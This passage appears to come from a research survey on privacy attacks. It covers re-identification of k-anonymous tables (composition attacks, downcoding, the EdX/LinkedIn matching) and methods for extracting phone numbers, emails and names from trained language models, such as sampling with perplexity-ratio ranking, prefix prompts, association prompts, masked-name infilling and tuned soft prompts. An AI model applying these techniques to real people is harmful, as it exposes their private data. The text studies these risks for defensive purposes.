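Suppose the forum's operator later publishes a second version of the table for a study of occupations. This version divides members into "Nurse" and "Other" and suppresses their birth years and districts. Each class again has three rows, and the nurses' treatments are none, migraine treatment and physiotherapy. Both releases are 3-anonymous, but the attacker can combine them to narrow Mara's treatment to two possibilities. She is in the district 402 class in the first release and the nurse class in the second, and only migraine treatment and physiotherapy appear in both classes.

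A third version could keep only the birth year, as "1987" or "Other". The 1987 class would contain the values "allergy injections", "none" and "migraine treatment". "Migraine treatment" would then be the only value that Mara's three classes have in common.

Sweeney described a version of this attack in 2002, in which joining two 2-anonymous releases on the medical-problem column produces unique rows. She proposed basing each later release on the first, or treating every column already released as part of the quasi-identifier. That works for a publisher who keeps track of earlier releases, but two organisations with overlapping populations may not know about each other's releases.

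*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an example in which two hospitals in one city each release a k-anonymous table. An employer knows that a 28-year-old employee has visited both. The employee's details match four rows in one table and six in the other, but only one diagnosis appears in both groups, so the employer learns the diagnosis. Ganta and colleagues also ran the attack on two census databases and found that ℓ-diversity and t-closeness were vulnerable too.

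The attack requires both releases to publish exact sensitive values and the attacker to find the target's class, which is not always straightforward. For a method that replaces each class's values with their average, choosing the class with the nearest average found the right one about 70% of the time. Ganta and colleagues do not call the attack a flaw in the schemes, whose designers had not intended them for independent releases, but a hospital cannot stop other organisations from publishing.

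### Tables with many columns

More columns make it harder to find k people whose values all match. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) describes a simple anonymiser for a table of random zeros and ones. It groups the rows into sets of k and, within each set, blanks the columns where the rows differ. The k rows match in a given column with probability 2 × (1/2)^k, since they can be all zeros or all ones. (The paper gives half this figure.) With k = 3 the anonymiser blanks three-quarters of the table, and with k = 5 it blanks about 94%.

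A better algorithm would group similar rows and keep more of the data, but this works only if similar rows exist. Most Netflix subscribers had no close match in the dataset, so making their full records k-anonymous would require removing most of the ratings that made the data useful.

Publishers usually avoid this loss by leaving most columns out of the quasi-identifier. The protection then depends on their guess about what outsiders know. Cohen points out that if they include every column, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness add nothing to k-anonymity, because no separate sensitive column remains. Defenders of k-anonymity had assumed that it would give meaningful protection at least in that case.

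### Downcoding

Cohen's downcoding attack challenges that assumption. It recovers values that the publisher has generalised, using no auxiliary information about any individual. His small example has four people and two yes-or-no columns, both in the quasi-identifier:

| Person | Old | Rich | Old, as published | Rich, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
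| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Hidden |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

The published version is 2-anonymous and minimal, meaning that the publisher generalised no more than necessary. Suppose an attacker knows this. If the two hidden values were both "No" or both "Yes", the publisher could have printed them and the two rows would still have matched. So one of the old people is rich and the other is not. The attacker can now write out the original table, apart from the order of the two rows, and that original table is not 2-anonymous.

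In this example the attacker does not learn which of the two old people is rich. The attack is more serious when the table has many columns. Cohen proves that for some kinds of data, any minimal anonymiser that generalises along a fixed hierarchy lets an attacker recover at least three-eighths of the columns in a constant fraction of the records, with probability close to 1.

The proof uses records that form clusters of about k. In a typical cluster, most records lie close to the centre in every column, while one outlier lies far from it in about half of them. The hierarchy lets the anonymiser describe a value as near the centre, far from it, or somewhere in the cluster. To hide the outlier among the other records, the anonymiser has to use the vaguest description in exactly those columns where the outlier is far from the centre. The attacker can therefore infer that the outlier is far from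 the centre in the columns with the vaguest description and near it in the rest.

The theorem shows that k-anonymity's protection depends on the data, even when every column counts as a quasi-identifier. It does not show that most published tables are vulnerable, because Cohen chose the data and the hierarchy to make the attack work and assumed the attacker knew the data's distribution. To his knowledge, none of the free anonymisation packages he lists guarantees minimal output. He leaves open whether the attack can be demonstrated on a real release.

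### The EdX students

Cohen's other attack used real data. Harvard and MIT had published records of students in their online courses on the EdX platform, after making the data 5-anonymous to comply with the US law on student records. The release covered 476,532 of the 597,692 students. The omitted 20.3% were disproportionately outliers and very active users, whose records are more likely to be unique.

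The publishers had protected 17 quasi-identifiers separately. Sixteen of them, one per course, combined gender, birth year, country, enrolment in the course and the number of forum posts there. The last was the set of courses a student had taken. But an acquaintance might know facts from several of these. Cohen combined all 17 and found that 7.1% of the students were unique. Some of their records could still be confused with others that lacked a gender or birth year. Excluding them left 1.9%, or 9,125 students.

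Even the set of courses alone was not 5-anonymous, since 245 students had a unique set. The publishers had first made it 5-anonymous and then deleted rows while processing the other quasi-identifiers. Cohen suspects that these deletions left some groups of students with the same set of courses smaller than five.

The quasi-identifiers also did not include course certificates, which people display on LinkedIn. Cohen considered an employer who knows an applicant's certificates, education and basic demographics. Of the 16,224 students with a certificate, 333 had a unique combination of these attributes, even allowing for missing values, and had also failed to complete at least one course.

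To test the attack, he paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiting service and searched by hand for 135 students. He matched three to LinkedIn profiles, and each student's EdX record revealed a course they had started but not completed. He is roughly 90–95% confident in the matches, which he could not confirm with the students because his university's ethics board told him not to contact them. After he reported the problem, Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

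Cohen found only three matches in 135 attempts, though a larger LinkedIn network or a more expensive account would have given him access to more profiles. The anonymization failed because of the choice of quasi-identifiers, a risk Sweeney had warned about. Cohen did not have the raw data for comparison, so the case does not show how much 5-anonymity reduced the risk.

### Predicate singling out

Cohen and Nissim ask a more abstract question: does a release help an attacker single somebody out in the original data? They call the attacker's description a predicate, a test that each record either passes or fails. Success alone proves little, because an attacker can sometimes isolate a person by luck. In a dataset of 365 randomly chosen people, "born on March 15" fits exactly one of them with probability

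365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%.

The baseline is much lower for a more specific predicate. A predicate's weight, w, is the probability that a random member of the population satisfies it. A predicate chosen without seeing the release isolates one of n people with probability nw(1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 1 in 2.7 million when w is one in a billion and n is 365. Predicate singling out means isolating someone with a very low-weight predicate far more often than this baseline.

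A k-anonymous table can provide most of such a predicate. Suppose it has many columns, and one class of k rows has a description so detailed that almost nobody else in the population would fit. The attacker adds a random test that each person passes with probability 1/k, for example by applying a scrambling function to the full record and accepting the lowest 1/k of the results. Exactly one of the k people passes with probability

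k × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹.

This is 44% for k = 3 and 41% for k = 5, and it approaches 37% as k grows. The combined predicate is at least as specific as the class description, so its baseline is close to zero.

Cohen and Nissim prove a lower bound of about 37% multiplied by the probability that the class description has low weight. The bound requires that the rows be drawn independently from a population varied enough for the random test to split them, and that at least one class stay below a fixed size. Mara's class would not qualify as low-weight, because many people outside the forum were also born between 1985 and 1994 and live in district 402. The result matters most for detailed tables, where the publisher tries to preserve as much information as possible.

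The attacker does not learn the isolated person's name or even whether the random test worked. Cohen calls such attacks potentially unsatisfying for this reason. He uses downcoding to build a stronger version that isolates many records at once with near certainty, again for specially structured data. Even the weaker attack contradicts an EU advisory body's view that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out.

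### The case for using it anyway

Defenders of k-anonymity, whose arguments Cohen sets out, reply that most of the famous attacks were on badly prepared data. AOL, for instance, had only replaced names with numbers. The defenders also argue that re-identification takes an expert, and that the law requires protection against reasonably likely attacks, a lower standard than cryptographers use.

Cohen offers the EdX data release as a counterexample to the first argument. Harvard professors with expertise in privacy and statistics oversaw it, the universities' lawyers guided it, and the team documented its methods. His LinkedIn search also needed little more than a subscription and patience. The argument from expertise is even weaker now that language-model agents can search for matches for a few dollars per person.

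The defenders' claim that generalisation lowers the risk is better supported. In Golle's figures, far fewer people are unique when a publisher gives only the year of birth. If an attacker knows only Mara's quasi-identifier values, the 3-anonymous table cuts the chance of picking her row from certainty to one in three. That is a real reduction for a small table with few columns, no related releases and varied sensitive values. Generalisation also leaves researchers with one truthful row per person, which Cohen acknowledges they would lose under differential privacy.

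## How personal details are extracted from a trained language model

To extract a person's phone number from a language model trained on their posts, an attacker has to recover it from the probabilities the model assigns to text. The model has no rows to search, unlike a k-anonymous table, which hides each person's row among others that look the same. The attack's success depends on whether the model memorized the number during training and on what the attacker can put in the prompt.

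### Why training stores a rare string

For each token in the training text, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. The penalty is 2.3 for a digit given a probability of 1/10, but only 0.1 for a digit given a probability of 0.9. No general rule predicts the digits of Mara's number, so the model can lower the penalty only by associating those digits with the words around them.

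Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested this by planting invented secrets in fine-tuning data, the examples developers use to adapt a trained model to a task. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion weights, learned to sort bank customers' queries by topic. Some examples also required it to write out a customer's four-digit reference code. The researchers made two versions of these examples, one with the code in the query and one with it blanked out.

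After training, the researchers hid the code in every query and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. They converted the rank r of the true code into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

Exposure is 13.29 for a code ranked first and 1 for a code in the middle of the ranking, where a typical code would fall by chance. Median exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when the code was blanked out of the training queries, but was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions when the code was visible. With the code visible, the model had learned to copy it from the query, which lowers the penalty as well as memorizing does and works for any code. A phone number that appears once in a forum post is like a blanked-out code, because nothing earlier in the post gives its digits.

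What a model stores depends on more than the number of repetitions. Codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came early in training and 13.29 if they came late. The early codes had the higher exposure when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, shrank during training. The median exposure of codes that appeared four times rose from 3.36 to the maximum when the researchers also trained the model on more frequent codes. An auditor therefore cannot name a number of repetitions that is always safe. The researchers limit their claims to fine-tuning, so the thresholds may differ for the initial training on web text.

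### Sampling without a target

An attacker with no particular person in mind can let the model write at length and look for passages copied from its training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. That average can include a few passages that the model predicts far better than the rest, so a small gap does not rule out memorisation of individual examples, although many people thought it did.

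The researchers generated 600,000 passages in three batches. GPT-2 wrote the first batch from an empty prompt and the second with extra randomness in the opening words. For the third, it continued the first 5 to 10 tokens of various web pages. The researchers then ranked the passages, starting with a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to a text's tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 0.9, it is about 1.11. Low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well.

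Perplexity alone was a poor guide. In the first batch, only 9 of the 100 candidates chosen this way came from the training text. Models also give high probability to a phrase repeated over and over, or to the numbers from 1 to 100. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2 with a second, smaller model from the same family, which had less capacity to store rare text:

signal = log(perplexity under the large model) / log(perplexity under the small model)

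Suppose a passage has a perplexity of 1.1 under the large model. If it just repeats one phrase, its perplexity under the small model will also be about 1.1, and the ratio of the large model's log perplexity to the small model's will be about 1. If it is a forum signature that only the large model has memorized, its perplexity under the small model might be 12, which makes the ratio about 0.04. An attacker would inspect the passages with the lowest ratios first.

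The researchers tried four other signals. One used a medium-sized GPT-2 as the second model, and another used zlib, a file-compression program. A third compared each passage with a lower-case copy of itself, and the last used the most predictable stretch of 50 tokens. The zlib comparison had the best hit rate, 67 out of 100 in the third batch, but it mostly found common text such as news headlines and software licences. The smaller GPT-2 models were better at finding rare strings, with 13 and 10 passages containing long random-looking codes, compared with one for zlib.

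The researchers examined 1,800 candidate passages and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 contained memorised text. Excluding news stories, 46 of these named individuals. Another 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, and phone and fax numbers. Another contained the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 also combined unrelated facts. One passage described a real murder but named a victim of a different crime as the killer.

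The researchers also measured how many times a string had to appear in the training data for GPT-2 to reproduce it. One training document listed links to Reddit threads, some of them many times. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion weights, produced every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest model produced none of the links unless the researchers prompted it with part of the link.

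The 604 passages are a small part of what GPT-2 had stored. The researchers could not reliably reproduce any of the third batch's 273 memorised passages from the same 5 to 10 opening tokens. They could reproduce nearly all of them by giving GPT-2 everything that came before the memorised text. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, express the difference with a formula for the chance that a detail C turns up in a model's unprompted writing:

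extractability(C) = Σ_S P(S) · P(C | S)

The sum runs over every text S that the model might write before the detail. If the model has stored Mara's number only as the ending of one post, P(C | S) is high when S is the rest of that post. But the model is very unlikely to write all of that text unprompted, so P(S) is tiny and the number almost never appears.

The ranking step is a form of membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) argues that success at membership inference is a poor measure of extraction risk. Suppose training raises the probability of the last four digits of Mara's number from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The tenfold rise suggests that her post was in the training data, but the model would still produce the right digits only once in a thousand attempts.

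According to Selvam and Ghosh, Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that extraction also works on production chat models by obtaining text containing personally identifiable information from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Recall from the preceding words

In prefix recall, the attacker gives the model the words that came before a detail in the training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly under greedy decoding when given the k tokens that preceded it in training. They tested 50-token continuations on the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile.

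The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the success rate, and each doubling of the number of copies of a passage in the training data added a roughly constant amount. *Shared Path* (2025) reports that longer prompts also increase recall in multilingual models. Larger models usually recalled more as well, though the largest version of MT5 was an exception.

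The percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues chose many repeated passages. They estimate that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. They also gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's successes depended on its training text.

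Personal details are much shorter than 50 tokens, and Subramani and colleagues tested them separately. Their 13.6% success rate on 483 details was for Pythia-6.9b, the largest of six models that they tested from the Pythia family, also trained on the Pile. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of exact completions:

| Model size (weights) | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 142) |
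|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 6 |

Recall of email and IP addresses rose with model size up to 2.8 billion weights and then levelled off. The phone number counts are too small to show a trend. The models produced the correct area code about five times as often as the whole number, but the surrounding text may reveal the area code, for example by mentioning a city.

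The overall rate does not apply to the whole Pile, because Subramani and colleagues sampled evenly from five kinds of source, such as academic writing and dialogue. The Pythia models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. The researchers chose them because their training text is public, which is rare for newer models. Without that text, an outside researcher cannot look up which words came before a phone number.

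Huang, Shao and Chang question how useful prefix recall is to an attacker in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022). An attacker does not have the preceding words if the training text is private, and someone who finds them in public text can usually read the detail that follows. The threat is more serious if an attacker can get the detail by naming the person, or has a copy of the text with the details blanked out.

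### Asking about a known person

Huang and colleagues were the first to separate prefix recall from association, in which the attacker knows only facts about a person, such as a name. They collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the energy company's emails that is also part of the Pile. They left out Enron's own addresses because these follow a regular pattern that a model could use to infer them from the names.

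The largest model Huang and colleagues tested, with 2.7 billion weights, completed 8.8% of the email addresses when given the 200 tokens before each one in the training text. When an ordinary sentence gave the person's name and asked for the address, the model got one right, or 0.03%. The best prompt without an employer or other extra facts imitated the header of a forwarded email and recovered 1.24%. The researchers had taken this format from the training text, which broke their own rule that the attacker should not have seen that text. When they also gave the model the address's domain and five examples, it got 37% right, but a simple guessing rule did better.

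Larger models recovered more email addresses, though they still failed on most. Shao, Huang and colleagues repeated the test on models with up to 20 billion weights in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023). With the email-header prompt, the largest model recovered 109 of 3,294 addresses, or 3.3%, nearly three times the rate of the 2.7-billion-weight model. For 40 of the 109, the training text contained the exact header used in the prompt, so the model could have succeeded by prefix recall. Excluding those 40, the rate is 2.1%. Other prompts recovered about 1% of phone numbers.

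Shao and colleagues expected association to work better when a name and a detail often appear close together, so they gave each pair a score:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of times the name and the detail appear within the i-th range of distances from each other. The weight wᵢ is 1 for distances of up to 10 characters, 0.5 for 10 to 20, 0.25 for 20 to 50, 0.125 for 50 to 100 and 0.05 for 100 to 200. If Mara's number starts 15 characters after the start of her name in one post, 40 in another and 150 in the third, the pair scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.8. The models were more accurate on pairs that appeared together more often or closer together. A forum that prints the author's name only at the top of a long post may therefore make it harder for a model to associate the name with details further down.

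### Filling in a blanked-out name

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on human-rights court cases, the Enron emails and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. They defined three attacks, which differ in how much the attacker knows.

"Extraction" can be defined more narrowly than usual, as an attack by someone who has none of the training text and tries to list as much of its personally identifiable information (PII) as possible. If C is the set of PII in the training text and C̃ is the attacker's list, which can have at most as many items as C, success is the expected value of |C ∩ C̃| / |C|. In reconstruction, the attacker has a training sentence with the PII blanked out, such as "___ moved to district 402 after the divorce", and tries to restore one missing item. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

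Earlier reconstruction attacks had the model continue from the words before the gap and ignored the words after it. Lukas and colleagues had the model generate 64 continuations and collected the names in them. They put each name into the gap and chose the one that gave the whole sentence the lowest perplexity. If the sentence had other gaps, a separate public model filled them first. On the Enron emails, this raised the success rate of the medium-sized GPT-2 from 0.67% to 7.26%. These emails often name the recipient near the start, so most of the text comes after the gap.

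The researchers then tried the attacks on models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much one unit of training data can change an algorithm's output. They used a sentence as the unit. The table shows results for GPT-2 Large without differential privacy and, after the slash, with it:

| Measure | Court cases | Enron emails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of PII found | 23.0% / 3.0% | 7.2% / 2.3% | 13.6% / 6.5% |
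| Extraction: share of attacker's list that was real | 29.6% / 2.9% | 35.4% / 11.6% | 14.3% / 7.7% |
| Reconstruction of names | 18.3% / 0.6% | 12.7% / 0.6% | 1.7% / 0.4% |
| Inference from 100 candidates | 70.1% / 8.3% | 50.5% / 3.8% | 28.3% / 4.3% |

The study's best-known result, that differential privacy still leaves about 3% of PII exposed, comes from the court cases. The figure was 6.5% for the health reviews, which are the closest of the three datasets to social-media text. Both figures exclude PII that GPT-2 already produced before fine-tuning.

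Some PII still leaks under differential privacy because a name can appear in many sentences, while the privacy guarantee covers each sentence separately. Lukas and colleagues found that items occurring twice as often leaked about twice as often. Some items that appeared only once in the training text leaked without differential privacy, but none did with it. Differential privacy also made the attacker's list for the court cases almost useless, since about 97% of its entries were wrong. An attacker with a short list of candidate names does better. Inference on the court cases was still right 8.3% of the time, compared with 1% for a blind guess.

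The researchers used software to find personally identifiable information in both the training text and the models' output. They expect that it missed some, so they treat their leakage figures as lower bounds.

### Names in hospital records

Organisations often fine-tune models on records containing names that the model never needs to write. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether such names leak anyway. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion weights to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge reports. The names were in the reports the models read, but not in the plans they learned to produce.

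To test for leaks, the researchers prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a name, which an attacker could get from an anonymised copy of the report. The smallest Llama model completed one name, the same as before fine-tuning. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, it completed 91, up from 25 before fine-tuning. But the result varied widely between training runs, averaging about 46 names with a standard deviation of 26.

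Larger models completed more names, but they did so even before fine-tuning. Gemma's 12-billion-weight version completed 51 names from the 50-token prompts before fine-tuning on the reports and 40 afterwards, so on this test fine-tuning did not make the largest model leak more. Szep and colleagues interpret the high counts before fine-tuning as a sign that larger models have more capacity to reveal PII. But the reports were private, so the original models had presumably never seen them, and the first 51 completions were probably guesses.

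Repetition also mattered less than in the earlier studies. It explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the smallest Llama model produced each name. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. This is probably because training never required the model to predict the names. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model had to write out the planted code, and it stored the code after a few repetitions if the code did not appear in the query.

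### Posts by invented people

Real social-media posts are hard to use in such experiments, because publishing the test data would expose the people who wrote them. Selvam and Ghosh built PANORAMA, a collection of texts about invented people, partly to solve this problem. They generated a profile for each person and had OpenAI's o3-mini turn it into a short biography, then write the person's social-media posts, forum posts, reviews, comments and classified ads. Phone numbers and email addresses appear more often in the ads than in the social-media posts, as they do on real websites.

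To measure memorisation, Selvam and Ghosh trained the 7-billion-weight model Mistral 7B on part of the collection. They made four versions of the training data, with every text appearing 1, 5, 10 or 25 times, and trained a separate model on each. They then gave each model the beginning of a text and compared its continuation with the original. The comparison used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A score of at least 0.8 counted as a match:

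| Type of text | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 25 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media posts | 12% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Forum posts | 4% | 40% | 32% | 52% |
| Online reviews | 16% | 40% | 44% | 52% |
| Blog and news comments | 8% | 44% | 56% | 56% |
| Classified ads | 4% | 36% | 44% | 68% |
| All types | 8.8% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 51.2% |

Repetition clearly increased recall overall, but the differences between types of text are less certain. Every rate for a single type is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 test prompts per type. If so, social-media matches rose from 3 to 7, and the dip in forum posts at 10 copies is a difference of two prompts. The gap at 25 copies is larger, with about 17 matches for ads and 7 for social-media posts. Ads follow a more regular format, which may make them easier to continue. Social-media posts are short and informal, so their openings may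 also give the model less context.

The test does not measure how many personal details the model recovered. A continuation could match 80% of an ad but get the phone number wrong, or include the correct number in text that otherwise differs too much from the ad to count as a match. To measure the risk to the people in the posts, researchers would have to check each phone number and email address separately, as Subramani and colleagues did with the Pile.

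## Where linkage and extraction match and where they differ

The claim that linkage explains extraction rests on four premises:

1. The attacker knows some facts about a person.
2. Those facts pick out that person's data in the release.
3. The data contain something the attacker did not know.
4. The attacker can tell a right match from a wrong one.

If all four also hold when the release is a set of weights, extraction is linkage with weights in place of a table.

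They hold for the table from Mara's forum. An attacker who knows she is a member can use her occupation, birth year and district to find row 4, which shows her migraine treatment. It is harder to tell whether they hold for a model trained on the forum's posts.

### Known facts in the prompt

Facts about a person can work as a lookup key for a model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *ProPILE*, built a tool on this principle so that people could check whether a model discloses their own details. Someone with M details puts M − 1 of them in a prompt and measures how probable the model makes the last one, aₘ. The model exposes a link between the details if

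Pr(aₘ | the other M − 1 details) > Pr(aₘ),

where the right-hand side is the probability of aₘ without any context.

Kim and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained partly on the Pile. They gathered data on 10,000 people whose names appeared in the Pile with a phone number, an email address and a postal address. If Mara were one of them, the prompt might give her name, email address and street, and the model would have to supply her number. On average, the model gave each person's real details a higher probability than details taken from someone else. The result was the same for family relationships, but for universities the difference was not statistically significant.

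Adding facts about a person to the prompt made extraction more successful, just as extra facts help in linkage. The model produced the exact email address about five times as often when given a name and phone number as when given the name alone. A second detail more than doubled the rate for phone numbers. But extra facts can also help a model guess. Given a street address, it is more likely to produce the local area code, even if it has never seen the person's phone number.

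Another experiment fits the comparison less well. The researchers put 20 artificial tokens in front of the prompt and tuned them on the details of 128 other people, so the tokens contained nothing about the people whose phone numbers they helped to recover. The researchers reported that exact phone number matches rose from 0.0047% to 1.3%. The first figure is puzzling because it amounts to less than one person in 10,000, yet elsewhere the paper lists five matches from a single hand-written prompt. If those were five in 10,000, the increase was 26-fold rather than almost 280-fold.

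An exact join has no equivalent of the tuned prompt, because rephrasing the query does not make Mara's row match any better. Linkage of free text does have one, because the matching program can be trained. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) tested how well a program could match Enron emails to the right person among 3,697 after software had replaced the identifiers. A fixed measure of similarity ranked the right person first in 0.93% of cases, and training the program on other people's emails raised this to 3.94%. So the tuned prompt distinguishes extraction from exact joins, but not from linkage in general.

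### Prompts that name nobody

Other extraction attacks need no facts about anyone. In prefix recall, the words before Mara's number might be "call after six". In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used stock phrases like this that often come before phone numbers, email addresses or web addresses. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, generated 10,000 candidate texts and kept the 1,000 that looked most like training data. These contained 28 real details from the emails, including 11 phone numbers and 14 email addresses. The first premise does not hold here, because the attacker had no particular person in mind.

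Someone who extracts a phone number this way may still not know whose it is. Huang, Gupta and colleagues suggest that the attacker could find the owner with a linkage attack on public information, like the one on Netflix, though they did not try it. For instance, if the model produced Mara's number, the attacker could search for it and find an old classified ad with her name. Linkage is a separate step here, because extraction produces the number without identifying its owner.

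The weights can also hold the auxiliary information instead of being the release. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) used language models to fill in details that had been masked in Wikipedia articles and court rulings. The originals were on the web, and the paper warns that a model may have been trained on them, which would inflate its success. In that case, the masked document is the release, and the attack combines linkage with extraction from the weights. The explanatory claim misses this combination because it covers only cases where the weights are the release.

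### Weights without rows

The second premise is that the attacker's facts pick out a person's data. In a table, that data is a row the attacker can point to. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, distinguish releases of individual records from aggregate releases, which include statistics and trained models. In an aggregate release, the published information does not map one-to-one to individuals.

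Some language models do have something like rows. Huang, Gupta and colleagues studied nearest-neighbour language models, which combine an ordinary model with a datastore. The datastore has an entry for each word in a collection of texts. The entry's key is a list of numbers representing the preceding words, and its value is the word itself. Given a prompt x, the system finds the k entries with the closest keys and combines their values with the ordinary model's prediction:

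p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

Here y is a possible next word, p_kNN is the prediction from the datastore, p_LM is the prediction from the ordinary model, and λ sets the datastore's share. If Mara's post is in the datastore, a prompt resembling it will retrieve the entries for her number, much as the choir's list leads to row 4. The operator can also delete those entries.

The same stock phrases recovered 35 details when the researchers put the Enron emails in the datastore of a GPT-2 model that had not trained on them. The phrases recovered 28 details from the fine-tuned model without a datastore, and 54 from the fine-tuned model with one. Extraction therefore works whether or not the system stores the emails in rows, and similar results do not show that the two systems store the emails in similar ways.

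One reply is that ordinary weights contain a lookup table too, in a less visible form. Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing*, treat some layers of the model GPT-J as a memory. A phrase asking for a person's email address acts as the key, and the address is the value. A matrix W stores many such pairs at once, so that multiplying W by a key k gives the corresponding value v. To remove an address, the researchers look for a new matrix Ŵ that minimises

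Σ ‖Ŵk − v‖² + Σ ‖Ŵk − v*‖².

The first sum covers the pairs the model has already learned, and the second covers the pairs to be changed, where v* is a harmless replacement for the address.

This edit is the closest equivalent to editing a row, but all the pairs share the same matrix, so the solution is a compromise. After one version of the edit, GPT-J's continuations of ordinary texts scored about 86 for word overlap with its earlier continuations, where identical texts would score 100. Its accuracy on a standard word-prediction test did not fall. By contrast, blanking Mara's treatment in the forum's table would leave the other five rows unchanged.

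The details an attacker can recover also vary from model to model. Lukas and colleagues compared the details they had extracted from different models and found little overlap, apart from some of the most repeated ones. In linkage, by contrast, running the same join on the same table gives the same result.

### Scattered posts

A table also helps the attacker by collecting each person's facts in one row. Suppose Mara mentions her job in one post, her district in another and her phone number in a third. The forum's table puts her job and district together, and could include her number. But if the developer trains on each post separately, the model learns to predict the number only from the words before it in that post. A prompt describing a nurse in district 402 would contain none of those words.

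The model could still connect the three posts if a username or some other clue appeared in all of them. It would have to learn that the clue links the posts and use that link when predicting the digits. Shao and colleagues found that models do better when a name and a detail appear close together, which suggests that this is harder than recalling a single passage.

Lermen and colleagues did not have to gather each person's text before re-identifying forum users, because each account's posts were already grouped under one username. In the test that split Reddit users' histories in time, their pipeline could draw on hundreds of comments. An attacker who prompts a trained model has no such collection to start from.

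### Names in the training text

Re-identification restores a link that somebody tried to remove. The forum's operator deleted Mara's name from the table, and the attacker links it to her treatment again. But training text usually still contains the names. If Mara's post gives her name followed by her phone number, a model that completes the post discloses the number without re-identifying anyone.

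Mara may be just as upset, since she gave the number to the forum's readers and not to every user of a chatbot. Replacing her birth year with a ten-year band can protect her in the table, but it does nothing about a post that contains her name and number.

The person at risk may not have written the text. Lukas and colleagues distinguish between learning who provided the training data and learning who it contains information about. These are the same people in the forum's table, because each row describes a member, but they often differ in text. If a cousin posts Mara's number, deleting everything Mara wrote will not remove it.

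#### When the developer removes the names first

Extraction resembles linkage more closely if the developer removes names before training. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) warns that occupation, geography, family relationships and medical history can still make sensitive facts recoverable. Suppose the forum's operator replaces Mara's name and number with placeholders and trains a model on the result. If the model later writes that a nurse born in 1987 in district 402 takes migraine treatment, someone with the choir's membership list can link the sentence to Mara. This is a linkage attack, with the model's output as the released record. The attack works only if the model has kept the facts about her together correctly, which models can fail to do. GPT-2, for example, attached a real murder to the wrong people.

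Models retain details specific to one person even after names are removed. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) studied hospital discharge summaries and defined an indirect identifier as a word that appears in only one patient's records. About 60% of the distinct words met this definition, though they made up less than 3% of the total word count. Half of the patients had more than 20 such words.

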